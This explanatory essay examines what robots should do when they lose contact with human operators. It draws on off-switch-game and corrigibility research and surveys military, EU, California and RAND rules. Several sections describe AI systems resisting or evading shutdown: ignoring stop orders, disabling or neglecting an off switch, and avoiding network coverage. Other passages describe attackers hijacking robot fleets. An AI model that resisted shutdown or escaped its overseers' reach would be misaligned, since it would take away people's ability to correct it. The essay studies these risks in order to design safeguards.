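Engineers can sometimes write a simple program to check for a hazard. A care-home robot could scan the barcode on a box of tablets and release the box only if the code matches the resident's prescription. This requires someone to foresee the hazard and store the right information on the robot. A general-purpose robot is attractive because it can do tasks that nobody listed in advance, but those tasks won't have checks written for them.

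The simple controller must also be independent of the AI it monitors. Barez and colleagues induced AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things. Other researchers have seen a robot's AI interfere with an attempt to shut it down. Barez calls for protections that work even when the AI is wrong, including a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. A person beside the robot can press the brake, but a distant operator needs a link to do so, so a robot with no link and nobody nearby has to rely on automatic limits.

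Its builders could also restrict it, once the network fails, to tasks whose main dangers those limits can cover. The care-home robot could keep carrying laundry along an empty corridor, with a monitor that slows it when someone approaches, and leave the tablets until a nurse can check the box.

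## The off-switch game as a model of what human correction is worth

A care-home robot that leaves the tablets on the shelf until a nurse can check the box gives up a useful action to avoid a dangerous one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this kind of choice with a small mathematical model. Its main question is whether a robot would let a person switch it off, but the same calculation gives the value of the operator link, because a robot that loses its link can no longer ask.

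### Act, stop or ask

The game has one human, one robot and one possible action. The action is worth *U* to the human, where *U* is positive if the action helps and negative if it does harm. The human knows *U*. The robot has only probabilities for it, but its goal is to get the best result for the human. It has three choices:

- It can act at once. The human gets *U* and has no chance to intervene.
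- It can switch itself off, which the game counts as 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields *U*, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A rational human approves the action if *U* is positive and blocks it if *U* is negative. Proposing is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E stands for the expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Without a human, the robot can only act, which is worth E[*U*], or stop, which is worth 0. The best it can do is max(E[*U*], 0). The difference is the value of the link:

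*value of the link = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)*

With a rational human, this value is never negative. Asking changes the result only when the human stops a harmful action the robot would have taken or allows a good one it would not have taken. The link is worth nothing only if the human would never do either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information cannot lower the expected result for someone who uses it rationally.

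The argument works because the human's decision depends on *U*. A lightning strike can also switch off a robot, but it is as likely to interrupt a good action as a harmful one. A lost-link routine that stops the robot is more like lightning than like a human, because it starts when the signal fails, whatever the robot is doing.

### A robot that underestimates a danger

In an invented example, a robot's action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. If a perfect overseer blocks the action whenever it is harmful and never when it is good, the average value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If the robot always acts without asking, the average value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1.

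A robot is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often things happen. Without a link, a well-calibrated robot would calculate that acting is worth −1.1, so it would stop and earn 0. An overconfident robot might put the chance of harm at 0.01. It would act because it expected to earn 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = +0.79, but it would actually earn −1.1 on average.

| Robot (invented figures) | Without a link | Earns without a link | Earns with a perfect overseer | True value of the link | Value by the robot's own estimate |
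|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | Stops | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Overconfident | Acts | −1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

When the well-calibrated robot loses its link, it becomes useless but harms nobody, whereas the overconfident robot becomes dangerous because it acts alone. Its estimate doesn't have to be as far off as in the example. Acting alone seems worthwhile whenever the estimated chance of harm is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%, so an estimate of 4% when the true chance is 10% would be enough.

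The overconfident robot also undervalues its link. It calculates from its own probabilities that asking is worth 0.99 and acting is worth 0.79, so it values the link at 0.2, a tenth of the true value. This makes no difference in the original game, where asking carries no penalty. But suppose each question reduces the payoff by 0.3 because of staff time and delay. The well-calibrated robot still asks, because asking is worth 0.9 before that deduction. The overconfident robot acts without asking, so its expected payoff is −1.1 even though its link is working and a perfect overseer is available.

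Learned software is prone to confident errors outside the conditions of its training, as when image classifiers labelled static as animals. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version of the off-switch game in which the robot uses machine learning to estimate what the human wants. It concludes that developers should avoid models that don't account for uncertainty, because a robot with such a model may disable its own off switch.

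Making a robot as unsure as possible is not a solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more unsure than the evidence justifies has a stronger reason to ask a human but produces less value, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Overseers who make mistakes

Suppose the overseer blocks harmful actions with probability *q* and never blocks good ones. The robot then earns

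*0.9 − 2(1 − q)*

which is positive only if *q* is above 0.55. With a worse overseer than that, a well-calibrated robot should stop instead of asking. At *q* = 0.5, for example, asking earns −0.1, because the overseer approves half of the harmful actions. The overconfident robot would have acted anyway, so the same poor overseer improves its result from −1.1 to −0.1. A company that wants to know whether its remote staff are good enough therefore also has to know what its robots would do without them.

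*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps and lets the human choose whether to examine each request or trust the robot. The original game is the special case where the human always examines the request. In a busy control room, *q* could fall because staff approve requests without examining them properly.

Overseers can also block good actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. They find that a robot generally has more reason to ask the human when it is less certain about *U* and the human is more reliable.

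An overconfident robot may misjudge this balance. Suppose an overseer blocks every harmful action but also blocks a quarter of the good ones. The well-calibrated robot earns an average of 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 by asking, which is better than stopping. The overconfident robot expects 0.99 × 0.75 = 0.74 from asking and 0.79 from acting, so it acts without asking, and the overseer can't block the harmful actions.

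### When obedience costs value

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives a robot a series of orders. The robot infers from these orders what the human wants, and it may then disobey an order that doesn't fit. Always obeying is best only if the human never makes a mistake. Otherwise, the best robot sometimes disobeys, and on average it does better than one that always obeys. For example, a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

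This advantage depends on the robot having the right model of what the human cares about. In simulations, the human judged each action by ten features. When Milli and colleagues left some of these out of the robot's model, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. When they added irrelevant features, the robot became more obedient and still did better than the blindly obedient one. They therefore recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

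A robot without a communication link cannot defer to a human operator. If its model is good, it keeps most of what it has learned from earlier orders, but if the model lacks something important, nobody can give an order that makes up for the gap.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect features missing from a robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often they match the actions it would have taken based on its model. If they differ too often, it keeps obeying. A company could use a similar test to decide which robots may leave network coverage.

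However, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that a robot could pass this test with a broken model. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a human's goals from the human's behaviour. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The human orders the good one every time, and the robot predicts each order perfectly. When the robot starts to choose for itself, it carries out the bad one.

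### A robot with a mistake in its goal

Carey's main objection is that the off-switch game leaves out the errors that people most need an off switch for. The robot in the game is unsure of *U*, but its probabilities are correct. A real robot's probabilities could be wrong because its programmers made a mistake in the formula it uses to work out what the human values.

In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that this formula has a plus sign where it should have a minus and, independently, a 50% chance that the human's preferences make a risky action very harmful. When both are true, which happens 5% of the time, the action is worth −50 to the human, but the robot values it at +54 and takes it whatever the human orders. These cases contribute 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the expected result. The human gains at most 2 in any other case, so the human does better on average without the robot.

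Adding an off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty formula gives continuing a higher score than shutting down. The robot treats the formula as certainly correct, so an order to stop doesn't change its decision.

A hard-coded rule that makes the robot shut down on command helps. The human orders a safe action worth 1, then orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky action instead. This earns 1 in the 90% of cases where the formula is correct and 0 in the others, or 0.9 on average. But if a route exists on which the shutdown command doesn't work, the faulty robot takes it and the losses return.

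Carey therefore argues for a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the system has large errors. Runtime assurance uses simple controllers for similar reasons. For a distant robot, the module would also have to activate when the signal stops, like the timer in the humanoid robot's work cell.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) adds two reasons why a robot might not defer to a human. It might not value learning, so the information in the human's answer would give it no reason to ask. Even if it does, it might not be certain that it will learn what people actually prefer.

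### When the robot and the human know different things

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. A remote operator usually knows some things the robot doesn't, but lacks some of what the robot's sensors detect. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examines this situation with an example about a software assistant.

A person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and leaving the code unused is worth 0.

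| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person must decide without knowing which kind of code the assistant has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2, so she agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

The assistant and the person do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Asking less often makes the question more informative, because the person can infer from it that the code is modern. She then agrees only if she has version 2.0, and the average rises to 1.75.

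*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) penalizes each question and each check, and finds a related problem. If a robot also asks when it should just act, the human cannot tell those cases from the dangerous ones and may shut down a good proposal.

Garber and colleagues' payoffs also show how much the value of a link depends on its use:

| Arrangement | Average result |
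|---|---|
| No link: the assistant runs legacy code and leaves modern code unused | 0.5 |
| The assistant always asks | 1 |
| The assistant asks only about modern code | 1.75 |
| Each side tells the other everything it knows | 2 |

The link adds 0.5 if the assistant always asks and 1.25 if it asks selectively.

Garber and colleagues proved that giving the human more information, or letting the human and robot communicate more, can make the robot defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2, the assistant's best policy is to always ask, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, its best policy is to run one kind of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. They also constructed games in which letting the assistant send one additional message changes its best policy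 from always asking to almost never asking.

In these games, better communication never lowers the expected result as long as the human and the robot both choose the best possible policies. How often a robot defers is therefore a poor measure of the quality of its link. A robot that defers less often may be using the link well or may be overconfident.

The result holds only if the human is rational, the probabilities are correct and answering takes no time or effort. Garber and colleagues also considered a person who draws no conclusions from the fact that the assistant has asked. Giving such a person more information can make the outcome worse. An operator who handles hundreds of requests a day may behave similarly, so designers shouldn't rely on the operator to infer from a request alone why the robot sent it.

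A robot that has lost its link could try to stop whenever a vigilant human would have told it to. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot in the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) framework meets this standard under four conditions. One is that the robot knows everything the human observes. A disconnected robot would often fail this condition, because its operator can't tell it about a road closure or a change of plan.

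### Whether a robot would keep its own link working

So far the link has either worked or failed, but a robot may be able to influence which happens. For example, it can drive into a tunnel or take a longer route with better coverage.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Among other things, a corrigible system should let people switch it off, avoid deceiving them, and repair or at least report a broken shutdown button. They argue that a system built to pursue a goal has a reason not to cooperate, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running.

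They also doubt that uncertainty about the goal is enough to solve this. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better and resist being turned off when people object to being drugged. It would be uncertain about the details of its goal but not about whether it has the right goal. Carey's sign error is a simpler case of the same problem.

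One proposed remedy is utility indifference. When someone presses the shutdown button, the system's score goes up by the amount it would have expected to get without the press. The system then gains nothing by blocking the button, and it still shuts down when someone presses it. But Soares and colleagues proved that, in their version, the system will not give up any of its score to keep the button working. For example, a system that writes software for heavy construction machinery will leave out the shutdown command if that saves even the slightest effort.

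A delivery robot with this kind of goal would take a street without coverage to save one second. By contrast, in the earlier example of the off-switch game, a well-calibrated robot would give up as much as 0.9 to keep its link, and the overconfident robot would give up no more than 0.2.

The indifferent system may also have a reason to press its own button. Soares and colleagues describe a coin toss that is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the system only watches, it gets 5 on average. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the compensation for being shut down is 10, and the system gets 10 however the coin lands.

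*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving a system several separate goals in strict order of priority, with deferring to humans and preserving access to the off switch both ranked above the task. The paper proves an upper limit on the probability that the system violates these priorities, even if it learns each goal imperfectly. This directly addresses the problem of an agent that won't give up anything to keep its off switch working. Strict priority could be impractical for a mobile robot, though. If losing coverage counts as losing access to the switch, the robot might refuse to enter any basement or tunnel.

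These are proofs about idealised agents, and Soares and colleagues note that resistance to shutdown becomes a problem only when a system is capable enough to consider disabling the button. A robot vacuum cleaner is not that capable, but a robot needs far less intelligence to neglect its communication link. If developers reward a learned robot for fast deliveries and leave network coverage out of the reward, it may learn to take shortcuts through places where nobody can contact it. Developers can prevent this by including coverage in the reward or by marking areas without it as off limits.

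### Delay, bystanders and the harm done by stopping

In the off-switch game, the robot waits for the human's answer before it acts, and the answer comes at once. Many real robots act while a human watches, so some of the harm happens before the human can stop it. Suppose an operator stops every harmful action, but only after a share *h* of the harm has occurred. In the earlier example, the robot then earns 0.9 − 2*h*, so never acting would be better if more than 45% of the harm occurs before the operator steps in. When Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, it had already begun to stop before a remote command could have taken effect, so the operator link did not reduce *h*.

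Waiting for an answer also has drawbacks. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that the human has to spend time and effort on each proposal while the robot stands by. A household robot that asked before picking up every mug would be practically useless, so the best robot sometimes acts without asking even when it is uncertain.

The essay also shows that a robot can have reason to ignore a shutdown order when the game has more than one round. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad one and the human tells it to shut down. The robot can infer that this action is bad but that the other might be good, so it gets a better expected result by ignoring the order and proposing the other action in the next round. The essay's solution is to let the human also answer "wait", which rejects one action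 without ending the robot's work. A remote operator likewise needs separate commands for rejecting a plan and for stopping the robot altogether.

*U* is the action's value to the human who holds the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a second human for future work. If an action is worth +1 to the operator and −20 to a passer-by, a rational operator who cares only about himself will approve it, and this counts as a success under the formula. The Russian pilots who attacked civilians in Kherson had working links and a clear view, and their decisions may have been rational by their own values. Waiting can also harm bystanders. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars asked for help when their software was unsure, as a robot in the game should, and one stalled car held up an ambulance.

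Finally, the game gives switching off a value of 0. This is mathematically harmless, since *U* can represent how much better or worse acting is than stopping, but it makes stopping look safe. Suppose the robot in the invented example is on a railway crossing, where stopping has a value of −5. Without a link, the well-calibrated robot now acts too, because −1.1 is better than −5, so good calibration no longer prevents harm. A perfect overseer would let the robot go ahead in the good cases and stop it in the others, for an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. The link is now worth 1.5 instead of 0.9.

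In Garber and colleagues' version, the value of stopping can vary from case to case, which is more realistic. Soares and colleagues ask whether a system that controls heavy machinery should give up control as soon as someone presses the shutdown button, since that might endanger people nearby.

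## What laws and proposals require when a robot loses contact

In the off-switch game, a robot that cannot ask a human has to choose between acting and stopping. Designers usually make that choice in advance, and in a few fields the law limits their options. Some rules restrict what a robot may do without its operator link, while others require a link but largely let the manufacturer decide what happens when it fails.

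### A clause that disappeared from the Pentagon's rules

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, used to contain a rule about lost links. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets by itself. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as drones, to be designed not to select new targets "in the event of degraded or lost communications". They could still attack a target that an authorised operator had already selected.

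The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no such clause. It mentions jamming and "communications degradation" only in a list of possible causes of weapon failure. Human Rights Watch (2023) traced that list to the 2012 text.

The deletion probably changed less than it seems to. A drone that began choosing its own targets when its link failed would have an autonomous mode, and the 2023 directive requires three senior officials to approve any weapon with such a mode before formal development and again before the military fields it. But the officials can approve such a drone because, as War on the Rocks points out, the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The old clause was also clear enough for an engineer to know what to build.

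The closest thing to a lost-link rule in the current text is a limit on time and place. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Suppose a drone has permission to search a stretch of road for tanks for 30 minutes, and its link fails after five. This rule doesn't require it to stop then, so it may keep selecting tanks for another 25 minutes. After that it must break off, because it can't get further input from the operator.

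The limit therefore puts a ceiling on correction time, which is useful, but the ceiling is as high as the commander sets it.

### Weapons that fall on either side of the line

Whether a weapon is autonomous under the directive depends on what counts as selecting a target. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank is too general to count, so a drone sent to find any tank of that model is autonomous. A missile that locks on after launch can still be semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the intended target will be in view when the missile's seeker switches on. The directive binds only American forces, but by its definitions the Russian Molniya, which follows a target its operator picked, would be semi-autonomous, and the V2U without a modem would be autonomous.

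Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* identifies a weakness in this scheme. Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Only the rules its crew has agreed to follow stop such a weapon from choosing targets. The 2012 clause put the restriction into the weapon's design, where it would still apply if the link were lost or the crew were careless.

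A second weakness is the exemption for weapons that defend a base or vehicle against sudden attack. These weapons can skip the senior review if they fire only at equipment and an operator can intervene before they do unacceptable damage. In 2012 the exemption covered bases with people in them and weapons mounted on crewed vehicles, so the supervisor was usually close by. The 2023 version extends it to networked weapons that protect a base from another location, and to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. The supervisor of a launcher several kilometres away needs a link to intervene, but the directive has no separate provision for what the launcher does if contact fails.

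The directive does not cover mines or any unarmed platform, so it does not apply to a military robot that carries supplies or wounded soldiers, even if the robot could run someone over. Any of the senior officials can request a waiver of the review "in cases of urgent military need".

One requirement is that testers show they can reprogram a weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered after it enters service. Drones already flying without a link would not receive the correction.

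### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That put the deadline at 3 September. The Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, lists its directives in *DoW Directives*. A copy of that list from 13 August still gave the directive's date as 25 January 2023, but it does not show whether the Pentagon issued an update later.

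Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks to American troops. He asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking them, and warned that an adversary might trigger an incident by manipulating systems that the military had fielded hastily. The United States could lose access to foreign bases after such an incident. If the link were also lost, the crew could not stop a manipulated weapon.

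Congress may also impose requirements. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, send their controllers adequate monitoring data, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses, which would help with the shortage of error rates that makes these weapons hard to judge.

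A strict reading of those requirements would rule out a weapon with no receiver, because nobody could supervise it or intervene after launch. Under a looser reading, a human decision before launch would count as enough supervision. The House of Representatives' version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon, and National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reported in October that the defence bill was not yet final. Liang adds that the office that would test whether the weapons work as intended faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

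The military has an argument for the looser reading. War on the Rocks notes that US forces are preparing for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and that autonomous weapons matter most in those conditions. It argues that the rules should emphasise human judgement before a weapon is deployed, since even many conventional weapons get no continuous oversight afterwards. That is true of shells and many missiles, but the argument weakens as the time between the decision and the explosion grows. A limit on that time, set in advance and in minutes, would address both concerns better than the current directive's requirement for an "appropriate" level of human judgement. Liang notes that "appropriate" still lacks a clear definition.

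### Machines in Europe that may not run unsupervised

The European Union has a much stricter rule for some civilian machines. Its Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The directive already requires a remote-controlled machine to stop automatically if it receives no valid control signal for a set time.

The new regulation adds requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines that handle their own essential safety functions without a driver's constant attention, such as driverless tractors or warehouse vehicles. Where relevant, these machines must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information about the machine remotely and alerts them to dangerous situations. The machine must not be able to operate unless that function is active.

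This rule is sensible for a tractor in a field, because the tractor can stop almost anywhere and the farmer loses only some working time. It would be much worse for a machine that had to keep moving to be safe, and it could make a network fault expensive for a large warehouse. It also does not ensure that the supervisor is paying attention.

The regulation lets a supervisor use the supervisory function to start or stop the machine or send it to a safe position, but not to drive it around at will. This reduces the harm from a mistaken command and would also limit what an intruder could do through the channel. If a safety component's behaviour can evolve through machine learning, an independent body must assess it before sale.

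### California's link for conversation

California has required driverless cars to have a communication link but has not relied on it for driving. Under rules from 2018, a company that wanted to test cars without a driver had to certify that a remote operator could receive each car's location and status and talk with its passengers. The company also had to monitor the link continuously. The rules allowed but did not require the operator to be able to drive or stop the car. The car itself had to be able to reach a minimal risk condition.

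In July 2026, California also began requiring driverless cars to carry a voice device that lets emergency workers nearby reach a remote human operator, under Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law. When officials send an emergency message about an area, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. In 2025 the Department of Motor Vehicles also proposed that companies answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, compared with the 53 minutes one dispatcher waited during the San Francisco blackout.

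These duties address the problems city officials had with robotaxis, but all of them require working communications. A car that has lost its link cannot receive the order to leave, and a firefighter next to it cannot reach anyone through its voice device. The only protection in that case is still the car's ability to find a safe place to stop.

### The United Nations talks

No treaty in force in late 2026 prescribes what an autonomous weapon must do when it loses contact. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had until 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement for a review conference scheduled for that November. The group can only make recommendations, and the states decide by consensus, so one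 government can block a text that nearly all the others support. Any agreement would bind only the states that later ratified it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that a growing number of states and other organisations want autonomous weapons regulated or banned. The UN Secretary-General had called for a treaty by 2026. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, limit how long and over what area others can operate, and keep those others under human supervision with "timely intervention and deactivation". Timely intervention against a distant weapon requires a communication link, so a treaty with that wording would go further than the American directive. A treaty that required only human judgement before launch would leave disconnected weapons legal.

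The civilian rules in the following table require some form of link, while the military rules in force do not.

| Rule | Working link required? | What must happen without one | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 version | No | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms select no new targets | Replaced in 2023 |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | No | Nothing specific; the attack must end at its limits of time and area | Rewrite ordered in June 2026 |
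| Senate draft | Yes, on a strict reading | A fail-safe must allow manual control | Not final in October 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, for supervision in autonomous mode | The machine must not operate | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| California's rules for driverless cars | Yes, for information and conversation | The car reaches a minimal risk condition by itself | New duties since July 2026 |

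### RAND's proposal for a guarded link

All these rules treat the communication link as a protection, but attackers can also use it to compromise a robot, as security researchers have done through wireless connections. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) try to preserve the protection while preventing such attacks.

They worry mainly about scale. Millions of robots may come to share the same software flaws, and an attacker who found such a flaw could send malicious instructions to many robots at once. The danger grows if the attacker has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, because AGI could help break into the robots and then direct each one separately. They acknowledge that experts don't agree on when AGI will exist.

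The paper offers a set of example policies for mobile robots, which its writers present as options that need further weighing. Several concern the link and what runs on board:

- Each robot would have an encrypted wireless channel that only authorised human controllers can use. They could direct it away from hazards, or take over if it malfunctioned or somebody hijacked it.
- Other wireless reception would be forbidden. Passengers in a driverless car could still go online, provided their connection was separate from the car's systems.
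- Robots would carry receivers for two kinds of signal, one that warns them to keep away from a place and one that makes them shut down safely.
- They would receive software updates only by cable, at rest, at an authorised charging station.
- The control software could not be AGI. It would be narrower AI, specialised for navigation and the robot's task. Vermeer and colleagues also suggest giving a robot no more computing power than its job needs, so that a hijacker could not run a large model on it.

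The restriction on computing power is meant to ensure that an attacker who hijacks robots has to steer each one over the network, which defenders can cut. If the robots can carry out a general instruction intelligently by themselves, cutting the network does not stop them, and it also shuts out the legitimate operators. A capable robot without a link is therefore hard to hijack, but it is also hard to recall if someone has already tampered with it, for example during an update.

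For the robots described earlier whose AI model runs in a data centre, a strict ban on other wireless reception would cut off the model unless regulators counted the data centre as an authorised source. The limit on computing power would also prevent the robot from running a large model onboard. General-purpose robots of this kind could then hardly exist. This is partly intentional, since Vermeer and colleagues want designers to favour specialised machines. They observe that a hacked vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid.

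### When a link costs more than it saves

The invented robots from the beginning allow a rough comparison between the benefit of a link, which lets an operator correct errors, and the risk that an attacker will use it to hijack the robots. The learned robot made one dangerous error in 1,000 hours. The error lasted half a minute with a link and 30 minutes without one, or two minutes without one if the robot could stop itself. If a company had 10,000 such robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, they would make 20,000 dangerous errors a year. An attacker who took over every robot for one hour would cause 600,000 minutes of danger.

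| Robot (invented figures) | Minutes of danger a year without a link | With a link | Saved by the link | Hijacking cancels the saving if it happens once every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot stop itself | 600,000 | 10,000 | 590,000 | 1 year |
| Stops itself in two minutes | 40,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 20 years |

The communication link is worth having for the robot that cannot stop itself unless attackers succeed about once a year or more often, but for the robot that can stop itself, a single successful attack in 20 years cancels the link's entire benefit. These intervals don't depend on fleet size, because errors and hijacked robots increase together as the fleet grows, though a larger fleet may attract more attackers.

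A minute under an attacker's control is also likely to be worse than a minute of ordinary malfunction, since the attacker is trying to do harm. If it is ten times as bad, the intervals become 10 and 200 years. No one can estimate the chance of such an attack well enough to say whether it would happen more or less often than once every 200 years. Still, the example suggests that the better a robot becomes at stopping its own errors, the stronger the case for restricting its communication link.

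Restricting what the link can do may help more than restricting who can use it. If the link can only stop a robot or send it to a safe position, as in the EU's supervisory function, a hijacker could strand the fleet but not steer it into anyone. If a minute spent stranded is a tenth as harmful as an ordinary dangerous minute, the self-stopping robot's link would be worth having unless attacks came more often than once every two years.

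Stranding robots is still harmful. Vermeer and colleagues include disabled cars that cause traffic jams among their threats, but an attacker could forge a signal to the shutdown receivers they propose and stop every robot in range. The receivers would need to be as well protected as the main channel, which is difficult if many sites, such as refineries and airports, are to have their own transmitters. An attacker with a jammer could also stop robots without forging a signal, if they are programmed to stop when they lose their link.

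Encryption also protects only against outsiders. Vermeer and colleagues fear that Chinese companies could dominate the supply of robots and give China a means of spying or sabotage in the United States. If the threat is a manufacturer or its government, a secure channel makes matters worse when the manufacturer has the keys. The proposal would also have to settle who decides which controllers are authorised, since an owner, a manufacturer and the police might each claim that right.

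The cable rule for updates ensures that a faulty update never arrives while a robot is moving, and Vermeer and colleagues expect it to make updates more regular, because robots have to charge anyway. But the rule also delays urgent fixes. If a company finds a dangerous flaw while its robots are at work, each robot keeps the flaw until it next plugs in. A human could use the secure channel to call robots back early, but only those that are in contact.

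### Costs, inspectors and definitions

Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities that make a robot useful are also the ones an attacker would want, so limiting those abilities makes the robot less useful too. They find few measures, if any, that would reduce the risk without some harm to American competitiveness, and they consider broad bans undesirable or impractical except in the most sensitive places. They would allow a robot vacuum cleaner in most homes and offices with very few rules but keep it out of a military command centre. Under their proposal, a manufacturer that wanted to add an ability would have to justify it.

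Enforcement may be the harder problem. Criminals can build robots that ignore the rules, and a legitimate company can satisfy the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. According to the paper, robots will vastly outnumber the officials who oversee them, so inspections may not keep up. An inspector can see whether a robot has a charging port and a receiver, and can test whether it stops on command. Checking whether its software counts as AGI is harder, because experts would disagree and a company could avoid the label by calling a very capable model specialised.

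The paper proposes creating dedicated institutions while the industry is young enough to change its designs cheaply, and cites the US aviation agencies as an imperfect precedent. Aviation is an encouraging example in one respect, because unmanned aircraft already have lost-link procedures and air traffic controllers know what to expect. But aviation authorities deal with registered aircraft and trained operators, while household robots have no flight plans or pilots.

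### Places where no signal reaches

A mandatory link is most likely to fail in some of the places where people most need robots, such as collapsed buildings, mines and the deep sea. How much this matters for RAND's proposal depends on whether robots must stay in contact or only carry a secure receiver. A robot that only needs to carry a receiver can enter a tunnel without a signal, but a rescue robot required to stay in contact would have to stop at the entrance and couldn't reach the people inside. The example policies require the equipment but don't specify what a robot should do when it loses contact.

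The paper also recommends that a robot that can no longer function go to a place where it can safely remain until someone collects it, such as the side of a road. Vermeer and colleagues say a malfunctioning robot should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then try to reach a designated shutdown area. A drone with nowhere to land should crash where it will not kill anyone. A robot has to locate people to follow this order, and that ability may be what has failed, as it did in Cruise's car.

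When a robot loses contact with its distant operator, the keep-away and shutdown signals are more useful than the main channel because a nearby transmitter can still reach the robot. Rescuers could carry a transmitter into a tunnel, and a hospital could mount one beside a ward. The people the robot might hurt could then still correct its behavior, and they are also the most likely to notice that something is wrong.

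Regulators could adopt the limits that the American directive sets for weapons and that planners set for Perseverance, and apply them to robots that must work beyond any signal. These limits are a permitted area, a time after which the robot must return or stop, and a list of tasks it may do alone. They could be loose in an empty mine. The objection is therefore a good reason not to require constant contact for every robot, but regulators could still require a robot that goes out of contact to stay within limits someone has checked.

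### Robots that no rule yet fits

None of the rules described here was written for a learned general-purpose robot in a home. The Pentagon's directive covers weapons, and California's rules cover cars. The EU regulation comes closest, but it excludes many household appliances, which fall under other EU laws. Its supervisory function is also suited to a workplace where someone's job is to supervise. In a home, the supervisor might be the owner, at work with their phone switched off, or a customer service centre in another country. If the regulation's strictest rule applied, the robot would stop moving whenever the Wi-Fi failed, even if it was holding a pan of hot oil.

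The rules also treat the link as a connection to a person. A home robot may have a working connection to its owner but none to the AI model that checks whether its actions are safe, or the reverse. The directive, California's rules and RAND's example policies don't specify what the robot should do in either case.

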